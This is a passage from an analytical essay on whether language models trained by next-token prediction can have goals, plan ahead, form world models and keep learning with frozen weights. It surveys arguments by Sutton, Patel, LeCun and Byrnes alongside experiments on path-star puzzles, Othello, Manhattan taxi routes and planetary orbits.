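Patel suggested that next-token prediction is itself a goal. Sutton answered that a goal must involve changing the world, whereas a model in training receives the same tokens whatever it predicts. Patel also pointed out that a model will predict how a user is likely to respond if asked. Sutton accepted that it would answer well, but did not count the answer as a real prediction, since the model would not adjust if the answer turned out to be wrong.

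Patel then argued that models do adjust within the context window. A model working on a maths problem may write that its approach is wrong and try a different one. Sutton repeated that the model makes no change in response to what happens. His answer makes sense if only a change in the weights counts, which excludes in-context learning.

Patel's most important reply was that pre-training provides a starting point. Imitating human text gives a model reasonable ways to approach a problem, so it gets some answers right, and developers can then train it on the results of its own attempts. A simple calculation supports him. A system that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would produce a particular ten-token answer once in 10⁵⁰ tries, so it would practically never receive a reward to learn from.

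Sutton's first answer was that prior knowledge has to be an initial belief about some truth, and text prediction contains no truth to check the belief against. His second answer was based on history. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he observed that general methods that exploit more computing power have repeatedly overtaken methods that build in human knowledge. He told Patel that starting from human knowledge need not be bad but in practice always has been, and he speculated that this is because researchers become attached to it. He repeated on Sequoia Capital's podcast in 2026 that prior knowledge and learning do not conflict in principle. The historical answer is therefore a prediction about how researchers will behave, not evidence that a pre-trained model cannot learn from experience.

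Patel and Sutton also disagreed about how children learn. Patel said that children imitate adults, and that nobody could work out how to hunt seals in the Arctic without copying experienced hunters. Sutton agreed that cultures pass on skills this way, but called imitation a small addition to the trial-and-error and predictive learning that people share with squirrels. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), Patel argued that imitation and reinforcement learning lie on a continuum, since pre-training also scores a model's guesses, though only one token at a time. Sutton had already objected that the text that supplies the correct token is never available in normal life. Patel's comparison describes training fairly, but it does not show that a model in use receives such a signal.

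### Feedback without a goal

Sutton's description of an intelligent agent weakens his second premise. The agent he described to Patel has a policy, which chooses actions; a value function, which estimates how well things are going; a perception component, which identifies the current situation; and a world model, which predicts the consequences of actions. He said that the agent learns its world model from everything it senses, of which reward is only a small part. An agent could therefore learn a great deal while in use without having a goal, although it would need one to decide what to do with the knowledge.

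A language model in use could receive this kind of feedback. Suppose a coding assistant recommends a function and the user replies, "That function no longer exists." As the model processes the reply, the software can compute a loss on each token, as in training. If the model gave "no" a probability of 1%, the loss on that token is about 4.6, which in training would produce a sizeable change to the weights. In ordinary use, this signal is available, but the software doesn't use it to update the weights. This part of Sutton's argument is therefore an objection to freezing the weights rather than to predicting tokens.

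But a user's reply is only a rough guide to the truth. People thank chatbots for bad advice and reject good advice, so a model that learned only to predict replies would learn mostly about its users, and about the world only as far as they reported it accurately. Supervised fine-tuning may also have made the model worse at predicting users, because it trains the network on responses, not the requests that precede them.

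### Rewards during training

The third premise, that predicting text supplies no goal, reasonably describes a base model but not one that has also gone through reinforcement learning. When a developer rewards a model for programs that pass their tests, there is a right thing to do in Sutton's sense. The model's actions also affect its next input, because the command it runs determines which error message comes back.

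Patel raised this point with the example of models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton agreed that such a model can have the goal of finding a proof. But he said that working out what follows from a set of assumptions is a matter of computation, whereas a system has to learn from experience how the physical world behaves. For example, a model can search for a proof and check every step without observing anything, but someone has to test a new alloy to find out how it behaves under load.

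This distinction weakens the computer-checked proofs of autumn 2026 as evidence against Sutton, since he had already allowed for success in mathematics. The proofs still refute the broader claim that a system that began as a text predictor cannot pursue a difficult goal. Programming is an intermediate case, because a computer can check whether code passes its tests, but only experience shows whether people find the finished program useful.

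The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports that Sutton narrowed his criticism in a 2026 speech to "ordinary" generative AI, meaning models that do not evaluate their own output while running. He contrasted these models with systems he considers capable of true discovery, including AlphaProof in mathematics and Claude Code in programming. Claude Code is a language model with tools for running and testing code, so Sutton's objection no longer covers every system built on a language model.

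### What happens to reward after deployment

A model can evaluate its output without learning from it. A coding assistant can run a test, read the error and correct its program, but it begins the next customer's project with the same weights because reinforcement learning normally stops at deployment. If a customer's program crashes a month later, the model receives no reward or penalty. This part of Sutton's argument still applies to current models, except those whose developers keep retraining them on user feedback.

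Patel, who defended language models in the interview, has the same concern. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build reinforcement learning environments where models practice navigating a web browser or building financial models in Excel. Patel argues that this approach would be doomed if AI were close to learning as people do. An employee who can learn on the job does not need a custom course for every piece of software in the office.

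Rewards in real work are also often delayed. Patel cited a start-up whose founders may wait ten years for a payoff. Sutton's solution is temporal-difference learning, a method he helped to invent, in which the value function supplies feedback before the final reward arrives. If a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 50%, captures a rook, and then estimates 70%, the 20-point rise reinforces the capture immediately. A founder who signs a first large customer can likewise treat the improved prospects as a reward.

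Someone has to specify the final outcome that the method predicts. Sutton told Patel that the reward function is arbitrary and could be winning for a chess player or perhaps nuts for a squirrel. He would also reward an agent for understanding its environment better, so that it could learn even when nobody was scoring its work. But a general-purpose assistant serves millions of people who want different things, and neither a better architecture nor a better learning algorithm would settle which outcomes should count. In July 2026 Sutton left Keen, the programmer John Carmack's AI company, to build a system that learns in real time (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*), and someone will have to decide which outcomes count for that system too.

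### A task that teacher forcing fails to teach

Bachmann and Nagarajan raise a more technical problem with feedback. Next-token prediction gives a model feedback on every token during training, but on some tasks the model can learn to predict nearly all of them correctly without learning what the task requires.

They demonstrated this with a path-finding puzzle. Several paths lead outwards from a central point, like the arms of a star, and only one of them reaches the goal. Each point has a number, and the model receives a shuffled list of the links between points, followed by the start and the goal. Take a star with two arms:

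- 12 → 30 → 7 → 45
- 12 → 81 → 26 → 9

If the start is 12 and the goal is 45, the correct answer is 12, 30, 7, 45. The only decision is whether to go first to 30 or 81, and it is easy to make by working backward from the goal. The link into 45 comes from 7, and the link into 7 comes from 30, so the first step must be to 30.

Teacher forcing lets the model avoid this work. When it predicts 7, its input already includes the correct 30, so it only needs to find the link that starts at 30. It can predict 45 from 7 in the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues.

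Once the model has learned the shortcut, only the first step still provides a useful training signal. To get that step right, the model must trace the whole path backwards internally, without intermediate answers to guide it. A mistake at any stage makes the result wrong, so training doesn't reward partial progress. With ten candidate operations for each of five stages, the model would have to find the one correct combination among 100,000.

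Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three models on 200,000 puzzles each. Two were Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and the third used a different architecture called Mamba. The models fit the training puzzles perfectly, but on new puzzles of the same shape they scored about 50% with two arms and 20% with five, no better than chance. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, even when it led away from the goal.

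The same models did far better when they trained on answers written backwards, from the goal to the start. They could therefore solve the puzzle, but ordinary training did not teach them to. The failure also differs from the accumulation of errors that LeCun describes, because it occurs at the first decision. On a five-arm star, where one guess in five is right, a model could recover with a verifier and a few retries. A few retries would almost never be enough in a task with ten such decisions in a row, where only about one sequence of guesses in ten million would be right.

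Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, reproduced the failure, then asked models for only the first step, which left no later tokens where they could use the shortcut. They still failed, so the shortcut's availability alone does not explain the failure. The models fail because the goal alone gives them too little guidance.

Frydenlund then rewrote the puzzle to list the links of each arm in order, with the start and the goal before the list instead of after it. With ordinary teacher forcing, models learned the task in all 11 training runs at every size he tried, from two arms to five. This format makes the puzzle much easier, because the answer appears in order within the question. When he shuffled the links again, every run failed. The failure therefore depends on how the data represent the problem as well as on the training objective.

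### Training a model to look further ahead

One remedy is to make the model predict several tokens at once during training. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, gave a network k separate outputs, one for each of the next k tokens. The loss at position t is the average over all of them:

−(1/k) × Σₘ log Pₘ(xₜ₊ₘ | x up to t), for m from 1 to k

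When k is 1, this is ordinary next-token prediction. When k is 2, a model that has read only the puzzle and the starting point must predict both 30 and 7, so it cannot use the correct 30 to find the 7. After training, the researchers used only the first output, so the model still wrote its answer one token at a time.

On stars with two arms of five points each, predicting one extra token raised accuracy from 50% to 100%, given half a million training examples. With ordinary training, accuracy stayed at 50% however much data the model received. Huang and colleagues also tested two harder kinds of problem. In Countdown, the model combines given numbers to reach a target, and in 3-SAT, it finds true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions.

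| Task | Next token only | Next seven tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 60.3% | 64.9% |
| 3-SAT | 10.4% | 87.5% |

Predicting several tokens can help even when there is no shortcut to block. Huang and colleagues designed a puzzle in which the path branches at every step, so the previous point never determines the next one. Ordinary training began to work on this puzzle and improved with more data, but predicting several tokens still worked better in most settings, especially when data or model size was limited.

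They argue that the extra output teaches the network to reason backwards. They prove that, in a simplified two-layer network trained on a very small star, the first layer learns to find the goal and the second learns to find the point that leads to it. Predicting the later token sends a training signal directly to the first layer, whereas ordinary training mixes the signals for the two layers. A larger, eight-layer network showed the same pattern of attention.

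Training models to look further ahead may make them worse at predicting the next token. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found this effect on children's stories with several such methods. The paper's own method trains a network to predict its next internal state rather than extra tokens, and it solved close to 100% of the star puzzles at every size tested.

These experiments used small models, most of them trained on a single kind of puzzle, so they do not show how often leading models fail in the same way. Developers have already adopted some of the remedies, such as the form of multi-token prediction used to train DeepSeek-V3. Reasoning in writing also helps, because a model that first writes "45 comes from 7, and 7 comes from 30" has broken the hard first step into easy ones. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest training on worked reasoning, but they doubt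 that such reasoning would be easy to supply for a task such as writing a novel, where an author may choose the ending before the opening scene.

### The equivalence with energy-based models

Another response to the problem of planning ahead is to replace next-token prediction with an energy-based model, an approach LeCun has worked on for many years. Such a model gives a single score to a complete answer, so it evaluates the beginning in light of the end. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) prove in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* that the two kinds of model can represent exactly the same probabilities.

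If R is the score of a complete answer, an energy-based model gives that answer the probability

P(answer) = exp(R(answer)) / Σ exp(R(every possible answer))

An autoregressive model instead scores one token at a time. Blondel and colleagues show that it produces the same probabilities if its score q for each token is

q(context, token) = r(context, token) + V(context with the token added)

Here r is the token's own contribution to R, and V summarizes the scores of everything that could follow. V is the logarithm of the sum of exp(q) over all possible next tokens, or zero if the token ends the answer. It is a version of the value function in reinforcement learning, the component that Sutton wants an agent to have.

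In the two-arm puzzle, suppose that a complete path scores 5 if it reaches the goal and 0 if it does not, and that each first step allows only one continuation. Neither first step, 30 or 81, scores anything by itself, but V is 5 after 30 and 0 after 81. The ideal next-token predictor therefore chooses 30 with probability e⁵ / (e⁵ + 1), or about 99.3%. Although it writes one token at a time, its first choice depends on the later part of the path.

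Calculating V directly is infeasible for long answers because the number of possible continuations grows exponentially with length. A vocabulary of 100 tokens gives 10²⁰ possible sequences of ten tokens. Training avoids this calculation. Blondel and colleagues prove that a model with the lowest possible teacher-forcing loss would have the correct V built into its scores. They conclude that the failure Bachmann and Nagarajan found comes from the difficulty of reaching that minimum, not from the objective itself.

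The two papers are compatible. Bachmann and Nagarajan accept that a perfect next-token predictor could solve their puzzle, but their experiments show that ordinary training does not produce one. The proof by Blondel and colleagues assumes that the model can represent any function, and it ignores errors from finite networks and imperfect training. Their experiments used tiny models with small vocabularies and short sequences. They acknowledge that the autoregressive model may have the harder task, since it must estimate the value of every possible future from the text so far, while an energy-based model can evaluate the finished answer.

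The equivalence therefore shows that a token-by-token model can, in principle, plan ahead. It does not show that any particular trained model does so, or that energy-based models would be no easier to train. It also does not supply the goal that Sutton finds missing. A model trained on human text learns scores that reflect how likely people were to write each answer, so V takes into account the rest of a plausible text. In reinforcement learning, the same mathematics applies with a reward in place of likelihood, and V reflects the chance of success.

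Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning*, gave a model feedback on whole outputs without a reward. They had the model write its own continuations and trained it to make their statistical features match those of real ones. In their experiments, this method was as accurate as reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, without needing a verifier. This is further evidence against Sutton's second premise, since the model learned from its own attempts with no goal beyond resembling good examples. But the method needs real continuations for comparison, which a deployed model facing a new problem does not have.

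## Whether language models have world models, and whether learning needs them

LeCun and Sutton both argue that predicting text does not produce a world model, so it does not teach a language model how the world works. Researchers have tested this with board games, taxi routes and planetary orbits. Their results seem to conflict, largely because the researchers mean different things by "world model".

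### Three meanings of "world model"

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term "world model" surprisingly ambiguous, since researchers apply it to learned simulators, video generators and several other kinds of system. In the dispute over whether language models have world models, the term has three main meanings.

- **A decodable state.** The system keeps an internal record of the current situation, and a researcher can read it. A driver who knows which corner the taxi is at has such a record.
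- **A correct map.** Everything the system does fits one consistent set of rules about which situations exist and how one leads to another. A driver with a correct map never gives directions through a street that isn't there.
- **An action predictor.** Given a situation and an action, the system predicts the next situation well enough to compare plans before acting. A driver uses one to work out that the bridge will be jammed at five o'clock and takes the tunnel.

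LeCun and Sutton both mean an action predictor. In the interview excerpted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, LeCun describes a function that takes the state of the world at time t and a possible action, and returns the predicted state at time t + 1:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

The state only needs to include what matters for the plan. Sutton calls a world model a transition model and does not limit it to physics. One of the examples he gave Patel was knowing how he had travelled from California to Edmonton for the interview. In his view, language models only imitate people who have such a model.

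### LeCun's case against learning from text alone

LeCun supports his view by comparing how much data a language model gets from text with how much a child gets from sight. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reported one version of the comparison on November 30. In it, a large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, or roughly 10¹⁴ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two megabytes per second, so the child has also taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

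The calculation gives that conclusion little support. In the Fridman interview, LeCun assumed 20 megabytes per second and a smaller collection of text, which gave the child 50 times as much data as the model. On his 2026 figures the two amounts are about equal, so the advantage of sight has to come from what the data contain. The number of bytes is also a poor measure of their content, because what a child sees changes very little from one moment to the next.

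His comparison of learning speeds is stronger. According to 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, he told a computer vision conference in September 2026 that a 17-year-old learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Developers have billions of hours of driving data and still cannot build a car that drives itself everywhere. He urged the audience to stop working on language models. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reports that he said in Seoul the next month that current AI replays knowledge people have accumulated, except in mathematics and software. Nam (2026), in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, reports his complaint that AI does not reliably understand physical laws or predict the consequences of actions.

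Leading models now take images as well as text, so an argument about text alone no longer describes them fully. But they are still weak where LeCun would expect. When Kelly and colleagues gave models questions that people find easy, most of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception.

### How LeCun's planner would work

LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta, and he founded AMI Labs to develop an alternative called JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture). JEPA starts from a difference between text and video. A language model can give a probability to every possible next token because its vocabulary is finite, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. If a camera pans across a room, the frames so far may suggest that a wall comes next, but they contain no information about the painting on it or the texture of the carpet. LeCun says he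 and his colleagues spent about ten years trying and failing to predict video in full detail.

JEPA predicts a summary of the next observation instead. An encoder turns each observation x into a list of numbers, its embedding. A second network, the predictor, receives the current embedding and an action a, and tries to produce the embedding of what comes next. Training reduces the squared distance between the two:

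‖ predictor(encoder(xₜ), aₜ) − encoder(xₜ₊₁) ‖²

Because the error is measured between summaries, the encoder can leave out unpredictable details. But it could also give every observation the same summary, which would reduce the error to zero without the encoder learning anything. Training therefore needs an extra rule that keeps the summaries informative.

A planner can then use the predictor to choose actions. Suppose a robot has to push a cup 20 centimetres across a table to a coaster.

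1. **Encode.** The encoder turns the camera image into an embedding that represents the position of the cup but not the grain of the wood.
2. **Propose.** The planner considers several sequences of actions, such as two gentle pushes or one hard push.
3. **Predict.** The predictor works through each sequence one action at a time. It expects each gentle push to move the cup ten centimetres, and the hard push to knock it over.
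4. **Score.** A cost function adds the remaining distance to the coaster and a large penalty for a spill. Two gentle pushes cost 0, and the hard push costs 100.
5. **Act and repeat.** The robot makes the first gentle push and looks again. If the cup has moved only eight centimetres, the robot makes a new plan for the remaining 12.

The main attraction of this design is that a new goal needs only a new cost function. The robot could move the cup to the sink instead without further training, provided it can predict the effects of the necessary actions. LeCun would also put safety rules into the cost function, according to The Decoder's report on his debate with Google DeepMind researcher Adam Brown.

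Long-range planning is an unsolved problem for AI. LeCun's usual example is a trip from his New York office to Paris, which no one could plan as a sequence of muscle movements. A traveller plans to reach the airport, which requires finding a taxi, which requires getting up from the chair, and fills in the details along the way. In 2024 LeCun said that nobody knew how to train a system to learn these levels of planning for itself.

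Results with robots are also modest. *얀 르쿤의 AMI랩스, 로봇에 '미래 예측 능력' 심는다* (김, 2026) reports an October 2026 talk in which Quentin Garrido of AMI Labs cited research with a 70% success rate on robot tasks. If failures were independent, a robot with that success rate would complete ten tasks in a row less than 3% of the time. Garrido proposed pairing a world model with a vision-language-action model, which chooses movements quickly. Developers usually build vision-language-action models on top of language models, so his proposal combines the two approaches.

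### Board positions inside a sequence model

The best-known evidence that predicting tokens can produce a world model comes from Othello, a board game in which players place discs and flip any of the opponent's discs that they enclose. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT network on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each move was one token, and the network received neither the rules nor a picture of the board. On new games, the move it rated most likely was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. The researchers then trained another network, leaving out every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still 0.02%, so memorized games could not explain the result.

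Li and colleagues looked for the board inside the network using a probe, a small separate network that takes the first network's activations (the values of its units as it processes the moves) and predicts whether each square is empty, black or white. The best probe misclassified 1.7% of squares, compared with roughly 26% for probes of the same kind applied to an untrained network.

A probe can find information that a network never uses, so the researchers also changed the activations until the probe's output showed a single disc in the other colour. The network's predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, later trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy.

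These experiments show that a next-token predictor can learn more than which tokens tend to follow which. The networks had a decodable state and used it. To keep that state up to date, they had to compute how each move changes the board, which is a limited form of action prediction. But they did this only for moves already in the transcript, and the experiments didn't require them to compare possible moves in order to win.

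### Taxi directions and a map of Manhattan

A network can also predict legal moves without representing much of the state. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns and 1,000 rows and continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes legal moves in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

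They therefore tested for a correct map differently. They trained networks on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections in their data. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "south-west". One network learned from the shortest routes between places and another from random walks. Both produced valid directions for new trips about 99% of the time, and 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible.

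One of their tests uses two different routes to the same intersection, with the same final destination. A network with a correct map should allow the same continuations after both. The network trained on shortest routes scored 10% on this test, and the one trained on random walks scored 50%. When the researchers drew the map implied by the second network's routes, it contained streets that pointed in impossible directions and crossed over other streets.

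They also forced detours by sometimes replacing a network's chosen turn with another legal one. The table shows the share of trips with valid directions.

| Training routes | No detours | Detours at 1% of turns | Detours at 50% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 97% |

The random-walk network's larger size and greater number of training routes do not explain the gap, because a third network of the same size, trained on 31 million slightly varied shortest routes, also failed under detours. Random walks contain many examples of what to do after a wrong turn, while shortest routes contain none. The same pattern appeared in Othello, where a network trained on championship games failed immediately when the researchers forced unusual moves, but one trained on random games kept playing almost perfectly.

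This supports part of Sutton's case, since networks learn less about the world from recordings of skilled behaviour than from recordings of trying things and seeing what happens. But the more robust networks also learned from recordings, by next-token prediction, so changing the data was enough to produce the improvement.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, then found an accurate map inside the random-walk network. For 99.6% of intersections, they could correctly read the taxi's location from the activations at least 90% of the time. They also edited the activations to represent the taxi at a different intersection, one move from its goal. For 94% of intersections, the network's next move was correct for the new location in more than half of the trials. A separate signal inside the network indicated the direction of the destination.

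The network stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activity. It made errors because, on long, unfamiliar trips, the pattern for the current intersection sometimes became so weak that others interfered with it. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct pattern, the share of trips that reached their destination in a severe detour test rose from 63% to 72%. The networks trained on shortest routes had much poorer internal maps, and the same method could reliably identify fewer than one in five intersections in them.

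A language model can therefore encode the rules of a domain and still apply them to the wrong situation. Beckmann and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Michael Lepori and others in which language models formed representations from their context but sometimes failed to use them when needed. This is a serious weakness for a model with frozen weights, because it can learn new things only from its context.

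Beckmann and colleagues also tested next-latent prediction, which trains a network to predict its own next internal state. At the same network size, it raised a probe's accuracy at identifying each street's destination from 82% to 95%. Like JEPA, this method trains a network to predict an abstract state, but the model it improved still produces one token at a time.

### Predicting orbits without finding the law of gravity

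A correct map matters for learning because it should make related tasks easier. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with planets. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the paths of the planets accurately, and Isaac Newton later found the law behind them. Newton's law also explained much else:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

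Vafa and colleagues trained a network with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated sequences of planets moving around a sun. The network predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet and used software to find the formula that best fitted its answers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas. None was Newton's, and three did not depend on distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

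The test was harder for the network than for the comparison model. A light planet's path depends very little on its own mass, while the force on it is proportional to that mass. The network could therefore predict orbits well without working out the planets' masses. This does not fully explain the formulas that ignore distance, because distance can be calculated from the positions.

The result fits an argument Sutton made to Patel. He said that standard training finds some solution to the problems it receives, but if several solutions exist, nothing in the algorithm favours one that will also work on new problems. In his view, systems generalize well because researchers keep adjusting them until they do. The taxi networks offer some support for this, since they formed a better map when researchers chose to train them on random walks.

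How far this applies to large language models is less clear. Their training data includes textbooks that state Newton's law, so they can use it without discovering it from orbits. Vafa and colleagues' earlier study tested large models of its time on puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle. The study also tested whether models accepted the same further statements after different clues that left the same seating plans possible, and on this GPT-4 scored only 21%. Most of the more detailed experiments use small networks trained on a single domain, where researchers know the true rules and can inspect the activations. The evidence about the leading models of 2026 comes mainly from the tasks they can do.

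### A proof that capable agents must have a world model

Some researchers infer a world model from what a system can do. In the debate with LeCun, Brown pointed out that language models solve Olympiad problems that were not in their training data and develop internal pathways for mathematics that no one programmed. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) formalized this kind of inference as a theorem in *General agents contain world models*.

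They consider an agent that receives a goal and chooses actions to reach it. A goal can consist of a sequence of sub-goals, and its depth n is the number of steps in the sequence. The agent need not be perfect. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible, where δ is its failure rate. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can observe the agent's choices can then work out how its environment behaves. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the error in the estimate is at most

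√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose an action works half the time. If an agent with a 10% failure rate can handle goals of depth 101, its choices reveal that probability to within about 7.5 percentage points. At depth 10,001, the error is below one point. An agent that succeeds at longer tasks must therefore have a more accurate model.

In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals. Suppose a lever opens a door 70% of the time. One goal is for the door to open at most k times in 100 pulls, and the other is for it to open more than k times. A competent agent will choose "more than k" when k is 50 and "at most k" when k is 90. It switches when k is close to 70, so an observer can estimate the probability from the agent's choices without looking inside it.

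Richens and colleagues also tested this method on agents in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. Each agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. The method still recovered an accurate model as long as the agent did well on average at long goals.

An agent that pursues only immediate results is an exception. To open a door on the next move, it needs to know which lever is most likely to work, but not how likely that lever is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that one can infer nothing definite about the probabilities from such an agent's choices. A language model that produces one token at a time can still pursue a distant goal, so producing tokens this way does not by itself make it an exception.

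The theorem supports LeCun and Sutton's view that general competence requires an action predictor. But it also weakens their position, because it applies to any agent that meets its conditions, whatever its architecture or training. A language model that became good enough at a wide range of long tasks would therefore have a world model, even if nobody had built one into it. The disagreement is then about whether language models can reach that level of competence outside fields such as mathematics and software.

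The original proof assumes an environment with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and rules that never change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that cannot observe everything and to agents with less general abilities. Neither version shows that the agent uses its model when it plans. The information is present in the agent's behaviour, as the street map was present in the taxi network, but the agent may still use it badly.

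### Why a world model does not make a system a learner

When the robot expected its push to move the cup ten centimetres and the cup moved eight, the prediction was wrong by two centimetres. The robot can use that observation to plan its next push. To learn from it, the robot also has to change how it predicts, for example by adjusting the predictor's weights θ:

new θ = old θ − η × (gradient of the squared prediction error)

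The gradient gives the direction in which the error grows fastest, and η sets the size of the adjustment. If the weights are frozen, η is effectively zero. The robot will get this cup to the coaster with another push, but tomorrow it will still predict ten centimetres.

A JEPA with frozen weights would therefore share the limit that Sutton objects to in language models, which he describes as a lack of surprise. It could take on new goals, since these change only the cost function, but it could not store a new fact in its weights, such as that cups slide further on a wet table. A designer could give the predictor a record of recent pushes as an extra input and train it to adjust its predictions accordingly. That would be in-context learning, and its limits would be as unclear as they are for language models.

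Updating a system's weights does not give it a world model either. An email provider can retrain a spam filter every night on the messages users report, and the filter will keep up with new kinds of spam without predicting the effect of any action. Some reinforcement learning methods also work without an explicit world model, by adjusting an estimate of how good each action is whenever a reward arrives. Frozen weights and the lack of a world model are separate defects, and a system can have either one without the other.

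A world model makes learning more efficient. A robot that learns how wet tables behave can change every plan that involves one, including plans for tasks it has never tried. A robot that had only learned which pushes earned a reward would have to rediscover the effect of a wet table for each task. The gain depends on the quality of the model. The orbit experiment shows that when a network predicts well for the wrong reasons, very little can carry over from one task to another.

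Even an excellent world model goes out of date. Richens and colleagues conclude that where an agent cannot feasibly learn how its environment works in advance, "some amount of online learning will be necessary", and that how fast the agent can interact with the environment will limit this learning. If Manhattan closes a street, a taxi network with a perfect map will keep sending cars down it until someone changes the network's weights or puts the closure in its context.

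## Whether fixed weights can support open-ended learning

A language model can learn from a sentence in its context window that a street is closed, because it already understands streets and closures. A new science is harder to add this way because the model lacks its concepts, which depend on one another. In March 2026 Byrnes argued that a model with frozen weights cannot learn such concepts, however long its context window. The replies refute the claim that this is strictly impossible, but much of his practical case still holds.

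### Byrnes's argument from imitation

Byrnes takes his standard of learning from systems such as AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. Such a system has one rule for choosing its next move and another for permanently changing its weights to improve later moves. It can discover strategies nobody has shown it, and its later learning builds on what it learned earlier. Byrnes puts the human brain in the same class. He complains that people often treat continual learning in language models as a problem of losing track of information, and he argues that no set of notes would let a 15-year-old do the work of a 35-year-old expert.

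His main argument is a thought experiment.

1. A deep Q network, an early kind of AI that learned to play Atari games, starts with random weights and plays Breakout. It updates its weights a million times and gets better and better.
2. A transformer watches the whole process and trains to predict the network's next move, much as a language model trains to predict the next token.
3. The developer freezes the transformer and lets it play.
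4. To keep improving as the network would have, the transformer must reproduce the effect of further weight updates. Its own weights cannot change, so it has to do this with its activations alone.

Byrnes does not expect the transformer to keep improving over the next ten million moves until it plays far better than anything it saw, even if its context window is large enough to hold all ten million.

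He does not think that imitation could never copy a learner. Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that considers every possible program, would succeed, but it needs an impossibly powerful computer. The difference lies in which hypotheses each imitator can consider. (A forward pass is one run through a network's layers, which in a language model produces one token.)

| | Solomonoff induction | Transformer |
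|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses available | Every computable algorithm | Whatever a forward pass of some trained transformer can compute |
| What it imitates | The deep Q network, including its weight updates | The same |
| Where it ends up with unlimited data | The deep Q network itself | The forward pass that comes closest to the deep Q network |

Byrnes thinks that allowing the transformer 10,000 forward passes of written reasoning would not help. In his view, the only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm does after millions of steps is to run it for millions of steps. Anyone who does that is using the learning algorithm itself and no longer needs the imitator. In discussion with readers, he added that he thinks reinforcement learning would not teach a frozen network to imitate such an algorithm either.

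Byrnes's argument makes it implausible that a transformer could copy another system's learning algorithm step by step. But a frozen model might learn well in some other way, just as a student can learn from a teacher without copying the changes in the teacher's brain. To rule that out, Byrnes needs to explain why no text in the context window could substitute for new weights.

### The sealed data centre and the unread textbook

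Amodei has suggested that longer context windows might be enough for the continual learning he expects of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Byrnes imagines such a data centre sealed for the equivalent of 100 years. He says human geniuses would come out with new sciences and new schools of philosophy, but language models with frozen weights would not. He accepts that future models might match what the humans could do in one minute, because people learn very little in a minute.

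In a second thought experiment, a model is given a giant textbook of an entirely new science in its context window. Byrnes predicts that the model would be unable to understand, criticize or build on the field. He also describes a version that researchers could run. They would train a model on text without linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, or anything derived from it. Then they would give the model linear algebra textbooks and ask hard questions that the books don't answer.

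Byrnes expects failure because each concept depends on earlier ones. For example, an eigenvector is a vector that a matrix stretches or shrinks without turning it off its line, so a reader who doesn't know what a matrix is can't understand the definition. A human student's brain will have changed by the time they reread the definition a month later, but the model starts every pass with the same weights and has to get from the raw text to a useful next token within a fixed number of layers.

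Critics reply that written reasoning removes this limit. Once the later layers have worked out what a matrix does, the model can write an explanation, and its early layers can use that explanation on the next pass. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can perform up to a million layer-steps in sequence. Reinforcement learning could also reward the model for writing explanations that help it later. Byrnes answers that the model's notes are like additional textbook pages, because each new pass still has to make sense of them from the beginning. He doubts that any text could explain eigenvectors in one pass to a model that had never encountered a matrix.

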